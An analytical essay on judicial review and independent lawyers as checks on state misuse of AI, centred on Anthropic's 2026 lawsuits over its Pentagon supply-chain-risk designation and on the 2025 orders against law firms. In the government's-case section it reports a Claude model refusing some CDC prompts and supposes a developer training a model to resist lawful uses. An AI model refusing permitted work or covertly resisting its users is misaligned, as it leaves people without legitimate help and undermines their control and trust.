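# Can courts and independent lawyers check state misuse of AI when they are under attack?

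## How a state can press an AI developer, and how courts and lawyers can answer

Governments want artificial intelligence for surveillance, policing and war, and private companies build most of the systems they want. Disputes follow when a company refuses a use, or when officials demand something that the law may not allow. The usual legal check on such demands is judicial review, a court's power to decide whether a government act is lawful and to set it aside if it is not. Judicial review needs independent lawyers, who can advise or represent a client against the government without suffering for it. In several countries, including Hungary, Poland and Turkey, elected leaders have weakened the courts, the lawyers or both. Can courts and lawyers still check a state's misuse of AI while that state is attacking them? This question is current in the United States, where in 2026 an appeals court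 in Washington upheld the government's blacklisting of Anthropic, an AI company that kept limits on military use of its models, a few weeks after a judge in California found a parallel blacklisting illegal (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

### How a government can press a developer

Short of nationalising an AI company, a government has six main ways to press it.

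- It can write its demands into the contract. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).
- It can stop buying, and make its suppliers stop too. A US supply-chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, excludes that supplier from defence systems and contracts. Anthropic received one in March 2026.
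- It can compel the company to serve it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require firms to accept and give priority to contracts for national defence, and Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use it to get the company's model without restrictions.
- It can order the company to hand over data or open its systems. In 2007 the US government directed Yahoo to turn over customers' communications without individual warrants.
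- It can forbid the company to talk about the demand. The FBI can attach such a gag order to a national security letter, a demand for customer records that needs no judge's approval.
- It can threaten informally. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the US Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association, a gun lobby, pursue its claim that a New York regulator had leaned on insurers to drop it.

Courts can review some of these forms of pressure far more easily than others. A designation or a compulsory order is a signed, dated act under a statute, so a judge can check whether it complies with that statute. A refusal to buy is harder to challenge because a government may choose its suppliers much as any customer does, which even the California judge who ruled for Anthropic accepted. Threats leave the least for a court to review. If the company gives in, there is no order to challenge, nobody has much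 reason to sue, and the public may never hear of the threat.

An "all lawful uses" clause in a government contract lets the government use a model for anything the law does not forbid. It replaces the developer's limits with the legislature's, which work only if the legislature foresaw the use and somebody can get a court to enforce them. If no statute covers, say, combining lawfully bought records into profiles of millions of people, the clause permits it.

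### What has to hold for review to work

Courts generally wait for someone to bring a case, and a case against a government succeeds only if six conditions are met in turn. A person or company must learn of the act and find a lawyer. The court must accept that the claimant has standing, which is the right to sue. The claimant must then win, despite the weight judges give to the executive's view. Finally, the court must grant a remedy while it can still help, and the government must obey the court.

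Review depends on six steps in sequence. If, for illustration, each step holds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have held, all six hold only about 53% of the time. A government that wants to escape review therefore doesn't need to abolish its courts. It can attack whichever step is easiest to break. Review can also prevent misuse without a lawsuit, since officials who expect to lose in court may drop a plan, but this effect fades once they stop expecting to lose.

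Secrecy can keep a state's demand for data from reaching a court. Customers usually do not know that a company has received a demand for their data, so only the company can go to court. It may have reasons not to, such as the cost, its other government business, or a wish to avoid publicity.

People who suspect surveillance but cannot prove it often lack standing to sue. US federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups lacked standing because they could not show that the government was intercepting their calls or was about to. Other systems have required less. *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing* (Versteeg 2026) describes how Hungary let any citizen challenge a law, whether or not it affected them,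 until Viktor Orbán's government, which took office in 2010, abolished the procedure. A blacklisted company can easily show injury, so the cases that reach judgment tend to concern corporate grievances, while a person whom an AI system has wrongly flagged may never get a hearing.

Once a court agrees to hear a claim, the claimant still faces deference, the practice of giving weight to the executive's own judgment. Courts defer most on national security, and they have respectable reasons to do so. Judges see few of the secrets, do not answer to voters, and could cause deaths by getting a military question wrong. But an official can invoke security for an act that has little to do with it, and a judge who defers without looking at the evidence will not find out. It therefore matters a great deal whether the court asks for the record behind the government's conclusion before accepting it.

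A government act takes effect during a lawsuit against it unless a court issues a preliminary injunction or a stay. A preliminary injunction forbids or requires an act while the court decides the case, and a stay suspends a government act or a lower court's ruling until a further decision. In Anthropic's challenge in Washington, the court refused a stay but expedited the case, which ran from 9 March to 25 September 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company can sometimes win back business it lost in the meantime, and a court can order officials to delete data, but no court can undo an arrest or an air strike.

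Judges do not control the last step, which is whether the state obeys. The state enforces ordinary law against private people, but, as Versteeg points out, only the state can enforce constitutional law against the state. Alexander Hamilton made much the same point in 1788, when he wrote that the judiciary controls neither the sword nor the purse. Governments often obey anyway, for reasons that include public respect for courts and the usefulness of a neutral referee. A government that does not want to obey can usually avoid saying so by complying narrowly or slowly, or by issuing the same order again on a new legal ground.

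### Three kinds of lawyer

A company's own lawyers, outside law firms and the government's legal advisers all play a part when a state presses an AI developer, and the state can put pressure on each group in a different way.

Outside firms bring the lawsuits. Their independence comes from not being employed by the government, but they have clients who need public contracts or official approvals. In classified matters, their lawyers also need security clearances, which the executive grants and can withdraw. In the interview *Why American Lawyers Must Fight Democratic Backsliding* (Wilkins and Cummings, 2025), Scott Cummings, who teaches legal ethics at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that a president who stops law firms from acting for his opponents disables the adversarial system. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since courts decide only the arguments brought to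 them. But Cummings concedes that American lawyers have a spotty record of defending democracy, and that lawyers elsewhere drafted the laws that weakened the courts.

In-house lawyers are usually the first lawyers to see a government demand. They advise whether it binds the company, whether to negotiate, and whether to call in an outside firm, so a case can end before an outside lawyer or a court sees it. Their client is the company, whose interests may differ from those of its users, and it is also their employer. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), the European Union's Court of Justice denied legal privilege in EU competition investigations to communications with in-house lawyers, on the ground that an employee cannot be as independent as an outside lawyer.

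Of the three kinds of lawyer, only the government's own legal advisers can stop a secret programme before it starts. Cummings, in *When Lawyers Attack the Rule of Law*, describes their special duty to make sure that legal decisions affecting policy serve the public interest and not a party. Presidents can get around them by replacing them with loyalists, or by taking advice on official decisions from private lawyers hired in a personal capacity. Donald Trump did the latter after losing the 2020 election, when senior government lawyers refused to endorse false claims of fraud. In 2025, about two months into Trump's second term, Cummings argued that the administration had screened its lawyers for loyalty and that they would not stand up for the rule of law. This was a forecast by a critic who was calling the profession to action. Even if it proves wrong, these advisers can be dismissed by the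 people they are meant to restrain, and their advice mostly stays confidential.

### How governments weaken courts and lawyers

A court is independent when it can use its powers free of influence or control by others. Its judges need not ignore public opinion or have the last word on the constitution. Canada's parliament can override its Supreme Court, yet few people consider that court captive. Versteeg's more practical test is whether courts can constrain politicians when it matters most without suffering retaliation. Governments can make a court fail this test in several ways.

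The most familiar tactic is to change who chooses the judges or how many there are. Orbán's party gave itself the power to nominate constitutional judges without the opposition's agreement and then enlarged the court. Older democracies have also enlarged their courts. In 2016 the US state of Arizona expanded its supreme court from five judges to seven and Georgia from seven to nine, and critics in both states called it court-packing. Kosař and Šipulová (2023) stress in *Comparative court-packing* that adding seats is only one of several packing techniques.

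A government can remove sitting judges by forcing them to retire. When Hungary lowered the judicial retirement age, the change looked neutral, but the oldest judges held the leading posts, and their departure opened nearly half of the lower-court presidencies (Scheppele 2018, *Autocratic Legalism*). Discipline can instead target particular judges. Politicians in Kansas repeatedly tried to discipline sitting justices after controversial rulings. Even when an attempt fails, other judges see that they too could be punished for a ruling.

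A legislature can also take away a court's cases or money instead of targeting its judges. Hungary removed many fiscal matters from its constitutional court's jurisdiction. North Carolina's legislature halved the administrative budget of the state's chief justice in a year of surplus. How far the US Congress could go against the Supreme Court is unsettled. *Court-Stripping, Court-Packing, and Court-Defying* (Bradley and Siegel, 2026) re-examines the well-known thesis that Congress may not remove so much of the Court's jurisdiction that it destroys the Court's essential functions, above all keeping federal law supreme and uniform.

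A government can ignore court rulings without passing a law. Poland's government refused to publish decisions of the constitutional court, whose rulings take effect on publication. A government can also act before there is a ruling, by punishing lawyers. It can cancel a law firm's access and contracts, as US executive orders of 2025 set out to do, or prosecute individual advocates, as Turkey has done. Punishing a few may be enough to deter others, because every other lawyer then has to weigh taking an unpopular client against the risk to the rest of their practice.

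Court capture happens when a ruling party takes control of a court through appointments, retirements, discipline or changed powers while the court stays open. Sobreira (2026), in *How Courts Die*, prefers the word "taming", arguing that a government that tames a court means to use it, whereas a captor may simply hold a prisoner. Unlike a closed court, a tamed one can declare a surveillance programme lawful, and under an "all lawful uses" clause that ruling determines what the developer has agreed to. Sobreira adds that a tamed court can obstruct later governments that try to reverse the changes.

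Court capture can be hard to tell from reform. Both Orbán and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey's leader, added judges to their countries' constitutional courts while also giving those courts many more cases to hear, and critics could not tell at first whether the changes packed the courts or strengthened them. Sobreira therefore looks beyond formal legality to the context and the leaders' stated aims. Versteeg looks at timing, and sees danger when a change cuts a court's power soon after rulings the majority disliked. Both tests take time, which helps the government, but capture takes time too. Orbán needed three years to take control of the constitutional court, even with a majority large enough to rewrite the constitution.

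Scheppele gave the usual definition of this wider method, autocratic legalism, in which an elected government uses its mandate and formally lawful constitutional and legal changes to remove limits on its own power and serve an illiberal agenda. She took the phrase from the political scientist Javier Corrales, who had used it to describe Hugo Chávez's Venezuela. Each step may follow the rules for making law, and may even copy a rule from a healthy democracy, but together the steps leave nobody able to hold the government to account. In her account, such governments avoid mass arrests of opponents and prefer economic pressure, which can also be applied to companies. They use lost jobs, hostile inspections and forced sales because few courts recognise a right against any of these.

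Scheppele's main cases relied on new statutes and new constitutions, which need a large majority. De Sa e Silva's *Autocratic Legalism 2.0*, which compares Brazil, India and South Africa, adds decrees, executive orders and the exploitation of gaps in existing law. A government can use these without a large majority. Pressure on AI developers mostly takes this lower-level form, since a designation or a compulsory order rests on a statute that an earlier legislature passed for another purpose. These tactics do not always lead to autocracy. De Sa e Silva found that democracy got worse but survived in Brazil under Jair Bolsonaro and in the United States in Trump's first term.

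## Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic easily got past the early obstacles to judicial review. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against the company on social media, so it learned of them immediately, and its injury was clear. It could also afford counsel, and hired WilmerHale, a large law firm that Trump had targeted with an executive order the year before. The dispute is therefore a fairly clean test of two later questions, how far judges defer to the executive and whether relief comes in time to matter.

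### The two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov, under a usage policy with fewer limits than the commercial one. It permitted uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, broadly the use of weapons that select and attack people without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, officials saw no security problem in these terms at the time. With the restrictions in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

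In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic that it must first accept an "all lawful uses" clause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, traded drafts by email from December until early March. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, on weapons and surveillance. Amodei defended the weapons limit by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake kills people. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing statutes were never written to address, so the clause would permit them.

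The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, answered in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If he meant it, the clause would have changed little about what the military did in the near term, and the quarrel was mostly about who had the final say. Anthropic's contractual terms gave it little practical control anyway, because the company could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor enforce the terms by technical means.

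### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and made no complaint about security. Then he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it did not, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it supply Claude without restrictions.

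It is hard to make both threats in good faith. A government can badly need a product while distrusting its maker, but it would hardly force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software for its military operations. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so no court has ruled on whether the government can use it to remove the usage terms from an AI contract. The California judge, Rita Lin, later treated his threat to invoke it as evidence that the Pentagon did not really believe Anthropic was dangerous.

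Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments that relied on it six months. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the handover. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted an order telling the Pentagon to designate Anthropic and barring every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from "any commercial activity" with it. Read literally, Hegseth's order barred a bank with a Pentagon contract from using Claude to draft its marketing.

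Agencies began cutting off Anthropic before the government had written its legal justification. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same morning Michael, who had just described the company as an unacceptable threat to national security, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

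### Why there were two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, goes back to 2010 and lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from the department's national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It gives the heads of federal agencies generally a similar power and covers information technology more broadly. Agencies have rarely used the second law, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

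The two laws define "supply-chain risk" slightly differently. Under § 3252 it is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Under § 4713 it is the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. A domestic company that is clearly not an adversary fits the second definition more easily.

The laws also send challengers to different courts. A challenge to a decision under the 2018 Act goes straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, without a trial court reviewing the decision first. Section 3252 has no special route, so a company sues in an ordinary federal trial court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on suing agencies. Anthropic used the court in San Francisco, where it is based and where it could also challenge Trump's ban and Hegseth's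 order to contractors. It filed both cases on 9 March, before it had seen the whole case against it. According to its opening brief to the appeals court (Anthropic, 2026), it did not receive the § 4713 determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | 26 March (day 17): injunction for Anthropic | 8 April (day 30): court refuses a stay |
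| Final ruling | 27 August (day 171): Anthropic wins on most claims | 25 September (day 200): Anthropic loses 2 to 1 |
| Who appealed | The government, against the March injunction | Anthropic, which has asked the full court to rehear the case |

### What the California judge found

Lin's March injunction restored the situation before the two posts. She called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al*. In April she refused to pause her case while the Washington court considered its own. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. In August she gave final judgment for Anthropic on its free speech and due process claims, and on its claims under the Administrative Procedure Act that the designation broke the statute and was arbitrary.

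The free speech claim depended on whether the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly. Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. Hegseth had accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum traced the growing risk partly to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not accept this, because the two restrictions had caused no trouble for two years, the private emails were polite, and nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute.

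The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic's final refusal and its public statement came on the same day. The memorandum is stronger evidence, because a security assessment has little reason to discuss a company's press interviews unless its author thinks public criticism makes a supplier untrustworthy. Treating criticism that way is close to the retaliation Anthropic alleged.

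As a fallback, the government relied on *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968) and later cases, which let a public body restrict the speech of its employees and contractors more than that of other citizens. Lin held that these cases apply when the government acts as an employer or customer, and that a customer cannot order other companies to stop dealing with a supplier. At the July hearing the government's lawyer agreed that forbidding Bank of America to use Anthropic's models for work unrelated to government contracts would be regulation. He denied that the Pentagon had imposed any such ban, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment*. But Hegseth had never withdrawn the sentence that appeared to impose one, and the government conceded that no statute authorised such a ban.

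On due process, Lin held that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for public contracts without first giving it notice and a chance to reply. She drew on *Hesai*, a ruling the Washington appeals court had issued nine days earlier about a company the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Michael's memorandum rested on a mistake about how Claude works, which Anthropic could have corrected in a reply.

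That mistake was central to the dispute over risk. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation. Anthropic answered with sworn evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, that an installed model does not change, and that the Pentagon and cloud companies test every new model before use. The government offered nothing to contradict this. By 24 March Michael had dropped the claim and spoke only of the risk in model updates. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Only the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic still singled it out.

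Lin thought distrust could not satisfy § 3252. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly for months. If being stubborn about a contract made a supplier an adversary, the limits Congress had put on the secretary would mean nothing. Hegseth had also ignored some of those limits. He declared that no less intrusive measure would do but gave no sign of having considered one, and his letters to Congress left out the legally required discussion of alternatives. The regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating the contract.

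Anthropic lost its argument that Trump's ban violated the separation of powers. The company had to show that the president had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority, but it offered little beyond passing references to procurement statutes. Lin still blocked agencies from carrying out the ban, on free speech and due process grounds. The ruling leaves open whether a president may order every agency to drop a supplier for a reason that is not retaliation.

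### The government's case

The government's case is better than its posts suggest. Voters choose the president, the president appoints the defence secretary, and Congress writes the laws both must follow. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company that forbids a lawful military use is making a decision that, in a democracy, belongs to people voters can remove. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the restrictions. An officer with minutes to act would then depend on someone in San Francisco answering the phone.

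The government may also choose its suppliers, which Anthropic never disputed. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. But ending Anthropic's contract would not have removed Claude from the Pentagon, because other contractors build it into the products they supply. The government argued that it needed the designation to reach those products. Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this concern in his memorandum, and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms. Still, the argument is a sensible reason for using some wider power than declining to buy from Anthropic.

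Another concern is that a model will fail when soldiers need it. Developers cannot fully predict what their models will do, and they train them to decline certain requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic fixed the problem, and nobody at the agency suggested malice, but similar refusals in combat could lead to deaths. A developer with strong moral views might also train its next model to resist uses the developer opposes, in ways that testing would miss. Security officials have to act on such predictions before harm occurs, and they know more about military operations than judges do.

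The last argument's weakness is that it applies to every developer, since any model can refuse a request at the wrong moment and any developer could tamper with an update. The government told Lin that it feared tampering regardless of what Anthropic's contract said, so by its own account, signing the clause would not have removed the danger. The argument supports harder testing or buying from another vendor much more than it supports declaring one vendor a national security risk during contract talks with it.

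### How the appeals court reached the opposite result

The Washington court first showed its approach on 8 April, when it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the United States was fighting Iran. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the three judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the supply of "vital AI technology" in wartime. That comparison strongly favoured the government and left out everyone except Anthropic and the Pentagon, including other contractors who might now keep their objections to themselves.

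At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested that the model's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the vendor, could be enough to justify the supply-risk label. Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

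They formed the majority on 25 September. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its information systems, by the department or its contractors, was a risk the statute covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He pointed to the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining military operations. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

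The two courts had largely the same facts, and Michael's memorandum was the main source of the Pentagon's reasons in both, but they asked different questions. Lin looked for some reason to think that Anthropic in particular would commit sabotage, and found none. The majority asked whether the secretary could reasonably regard a constrained and unpredictable model, from a vendor he did not trust, as a danger to operations. Anthropic's best evidence, that it cannot reach its model after delivery, hardly matters to the majority's question, because the company may still have trained the model before delivery to refuse an order.

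Some of the gap between the rulings comes from the statutes. A judge could consistently hold that Anthropic is not an "adversary" under § 3252 but is a person who might "manipulate" a product under § 4713. The free speech rulings are harder to reconcile, because the same First Amendment applies whichever statute a secretary cites. Hegseth published one set of reasons and signed both designations on the same day. Lin found that he acted to punish speech, and the majority found that he did not. *Anthropic touts district court win in appellate blacklisting fight* (Miller, 2026) reported that the two sides were arguing in Washington in early September over how much weight her judgment should carry. The judgment did not bind the appeals court, which sits in a different circuit.

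Critics of the majority have focused on how it defined a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court took the meaning of key terms from a dictionary, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that supported Anthropic in the case, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less sure where they stand. Both sources favour the losing side, but the worry about scope is fair because many products have built-in limits. For example, a drone sold to the military could stop working at a bad moment if its software prevents it from flying near airports.

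### Judge Henderson's dissent

Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third judge, voted for Anthropic, although she had recorded no objection when the panel refused a stay in April. At the May hearing she strongly criticised Hegseth's decision, while her two colleagues doubted that a court could second-guess it.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her dissent as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk, but the summary has probably left out a "not". That argument would be an odd reason to vote for Anthropic, and it fits badly with what she said in May. She could in theory have accepted that Anthropic met the definition and objected to the procedure instead, but nothing else in the public account of the case points to that.

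Henderson's vote matters partly because it shows that the split did not follow party lines. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, appointed her, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. A deferential ruling by two Trump appointees is not evidence of a captured court, because American judges deferred to the executive on military matters long before Trump, and a sincere believer in presidential control of the armed forces could have written the majority's opinion. But for a company that needs protection, the result is the same whether a judge defers out of conviction or loyalty.

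### Who came to Anthropic's side

Friend-of-the-court briefs are written arguments from people who are not parties to a case. The Washington docket shows fifteen for Anthropic and one for the government, from a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Anthropic's supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, also filed in support.

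The supporting briefs evidently did not persuade the majority, but the former officers' support weakens the claim that anyone who understands military needs would side with Hegseth. The briefs also show that big commercial law firms were still willing to sign a year after the executive orders against law firms. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, for instance, filed the brief of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026). However, signing a supporting brief is easier than running the case, and Anthropic was rich and popular with other companies, so firms may not be as willing to help clients who are neither.

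### What Anthropic lost while it waited

The injunction came 17 days after the lawsuit, which is fast for a court. But 27 days had passed since Trump's post, and the damage was well under way. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Law firms sent clients alerts suggesting that Pentagon contractors might want to reconsider their ties with Anthropic.

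Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. By September, Reuters reported, it was saying that the designation had already cost it billions. Nobody outside the company can check either figure. The government pointed to press reports in April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction had lifted most of the restrictions. Still, it suggests that the company was never close to collapse. A smaller developer that sold mostly to the government might not have lasted 200 days.

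The Washington designation stayed in force throughout. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that ended at the beginning of September, about three weeks before the appeals court ruled. If the Pentagon met that deadline, it had already removed Claude from the systems the California injunction did not protect, so even a victory for Anthropic would have come too late to prevent the removal. The court had expedited the case, but two further rounds of written argument followed the May hearing. The second came after the Pentagon had answered Anthropic's request to reconsider the designation, when the court joined a second petition to the first. Henderson opposed that round.

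Lin cited the government's own contacts with Anthropic as further evidence that the fear of sabotage was not genuine. In April, while government lawyers were defending the blacklist, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities. News outlets reported the same month that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

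Together, the rulings leave a partial blacklist in place. Civilian agencies that Lin's order covers cannot carry out Trump's ban, and Hegseth's order against all commerce with Anthropic has no legal force. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. But a contractor may find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere than to keep it apart from military work. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome told contractors that they could consider ending their use of Anthropic products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Such caution may bring back some of the boycott that Lin struck down.

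Neither court ruled on whether the law allows the surveillance that Anthropic feared, or on whether the Pentagon may insist on "all lawful uses" from every vendor. The department could still replace Anthropic with a vendor that had fewer objections. Even a complete win in both courts would have protected a company's right to refuse and to criticise, but it would not have protected anyone from surveillance that uses another company's model.

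### The appeals still open

On 13 October Anthropic asked the Washington court for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full court. It argued that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions of the Supreme Court and the appeals court, and with Lin's judgment.

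The petition's best argument may be the one about procedure. The 2018 Act normally requires an agency to notify a supplier and let it respond before excluding it, with an exception for urgent national security needs. Hegseth used the exception, yet he also demanded that Anthropic keep supplying Claude to the Pentagon for up to six months, and his own negotiator thought a deal was close. The government can rightly say that an army at war cannot replace its software overnight, but that does not explain why the Pentagon could not have taken a few days of those six months to hear Anthropic's reply, which would have corrected Michael's mistake about access to deployed models. *Hesai* is awkward for the majority because the same court had insisted on notice and a chance to respond in that case a few weeks earlier.

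Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court is likely to rehear Anthropic's case, although such rehearings are rare. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. Because he chose cases that ended in reversal, they are not evidence of how likely a rehearing is here, but they show that the full court is willing to step in. The petition was undecided when he wrote on 20 November, and the designation remains in force while it is pending.

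On 2 April, the government appealed against Lin's preliminary injunction in the California case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides then agreed to put the appeal on hold until the Washington court ruled, which it now has. But the August judgment has overtaken the preliminary injunction, so the government would need to appeal against the judgment itself to undo Lin's findings. It is unclear whether it has done so. If it does appeal, and the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin while the Washington ruling stands, two appeals courts will have disagreed about whether the same officials punished the same company for its speech. The Supreme Court often takes cases to settle such conflicts.

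## The US executive orders against law firms

WilmerHale, a large law firm, was willing to run Anthropic's case. In early 2025, a company in Anthropic's position might well have failed to find such a firm. Between February and April of that year, Trump issued a series of directives punishing large firms that had represented his opponents or employed lawyers he regarded as enemies.

### What Trump ordered

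The order of 6 March 2025 against Perkins Coie, a firm with about 1,200 lawyers, set the pattern. Trump's complaint went back to 2016, when lawyers at the firm worked for Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and hired Fusion GPS, the research company behind a dossier on his alleged links to Russia. The firm's clients also beat all but one of the challenges his campaign brought to the 2020 election result, and in February 2025 the firm sued over his ban on transgender people in the armed forces. In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Beryl Howell, the federal trial judge in Washington who heard the firm's challenge, traced the order to this work. Trump told federal agencies to:

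- suspend every security clearance held by anyone at the firm, pending a review, and stop providing it with government goods and services, including the secure rooms in which people read classified files;
- make government contractors disclose any business they did with the firm, even if it had nothing to do with their contracts, and end contracts on which the firm had worked, as far as the law allowed;
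- limit the firm's access to federal buildings and officials' dealings with its staff;
- hire nobody from the firm without a special waiver.

He also had the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against discrimination at work, examine whether large firms favoured certain races in hiring and promotion. Eleven days later, its acting chair sent Perkins Coie an 11-page letter asking for records, some going back a decade.

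These measures were a poor match for the stated grievance. The hiring ban covered even the mailroom staff. About 24 people at the firm held security clearances, two of them for their duties as military reservists. None of the clearance holders had worked on the Fusion GPS matter or the transgender case, and the lawyers who hired Fusion GPS had left at least three years earlier.

### Why clients can leave before a judge rules

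The demand that contractors disclose their ties to Perkins Coie was probably the most dangerous part of the order, though it imposed nothing directly on the firm. The firm's fifteen biggest clients all had federal contracts or subcontracts, and together they brought in almost a quarter of its revenue. Each now had to consider whether its choice of lawyer might lose it government business.

Suppose a manufacturer earns $200 million a year from federal contracts, which no other customer could replace, and could move its legal work to another good firm for $1 million. Moving is the cheaper choice if the manufacturer sees more than a 1-in-200 chance that staying would lose it a year of that income. This holds even if it thinks the order is unlawful and unlikely to survive a week in court.

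On the day Trump signed the order, a client of seven years stopped using Perkins Coie in litigation before the agency concerned. The next day, a contractor that had been a client for 35 years hired other lawyers for two pending matters, and five more clients withdrew work. An official refused to let the firm's lawyers attend a scheduled meeting, so the client in that matter, which had paid over $1 million in fees, hired another firm. Perkins Coie sued on 11 March, and Howell temporarily blocked most of the order the following day. This was about as fast as a court can act, but clients had already withdrawn work.

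Howell's ruling also did not remove the threat at once. The government told agencies to stop enforcing the order but did not make all of them withdraw the questions they had already sent to contractors, and Howell had to clarify her ruling a week later. Even when a judge forbids agencies to punish a firm's clients, those clients can still leave the firm.

Trump issued an executive order against Paul Weiss, a New York law firm, on 14 March. Brad Karp, then the firm's chairman, explained its deal with the administration by writing to staff that even if the firm won in court, clients would still think it was out of favour with the administration. Law firms are also more fragile than most companies because their partners can leave for a competitor and take clients with them, so each partner who fears that others will leave has a reason to go first.

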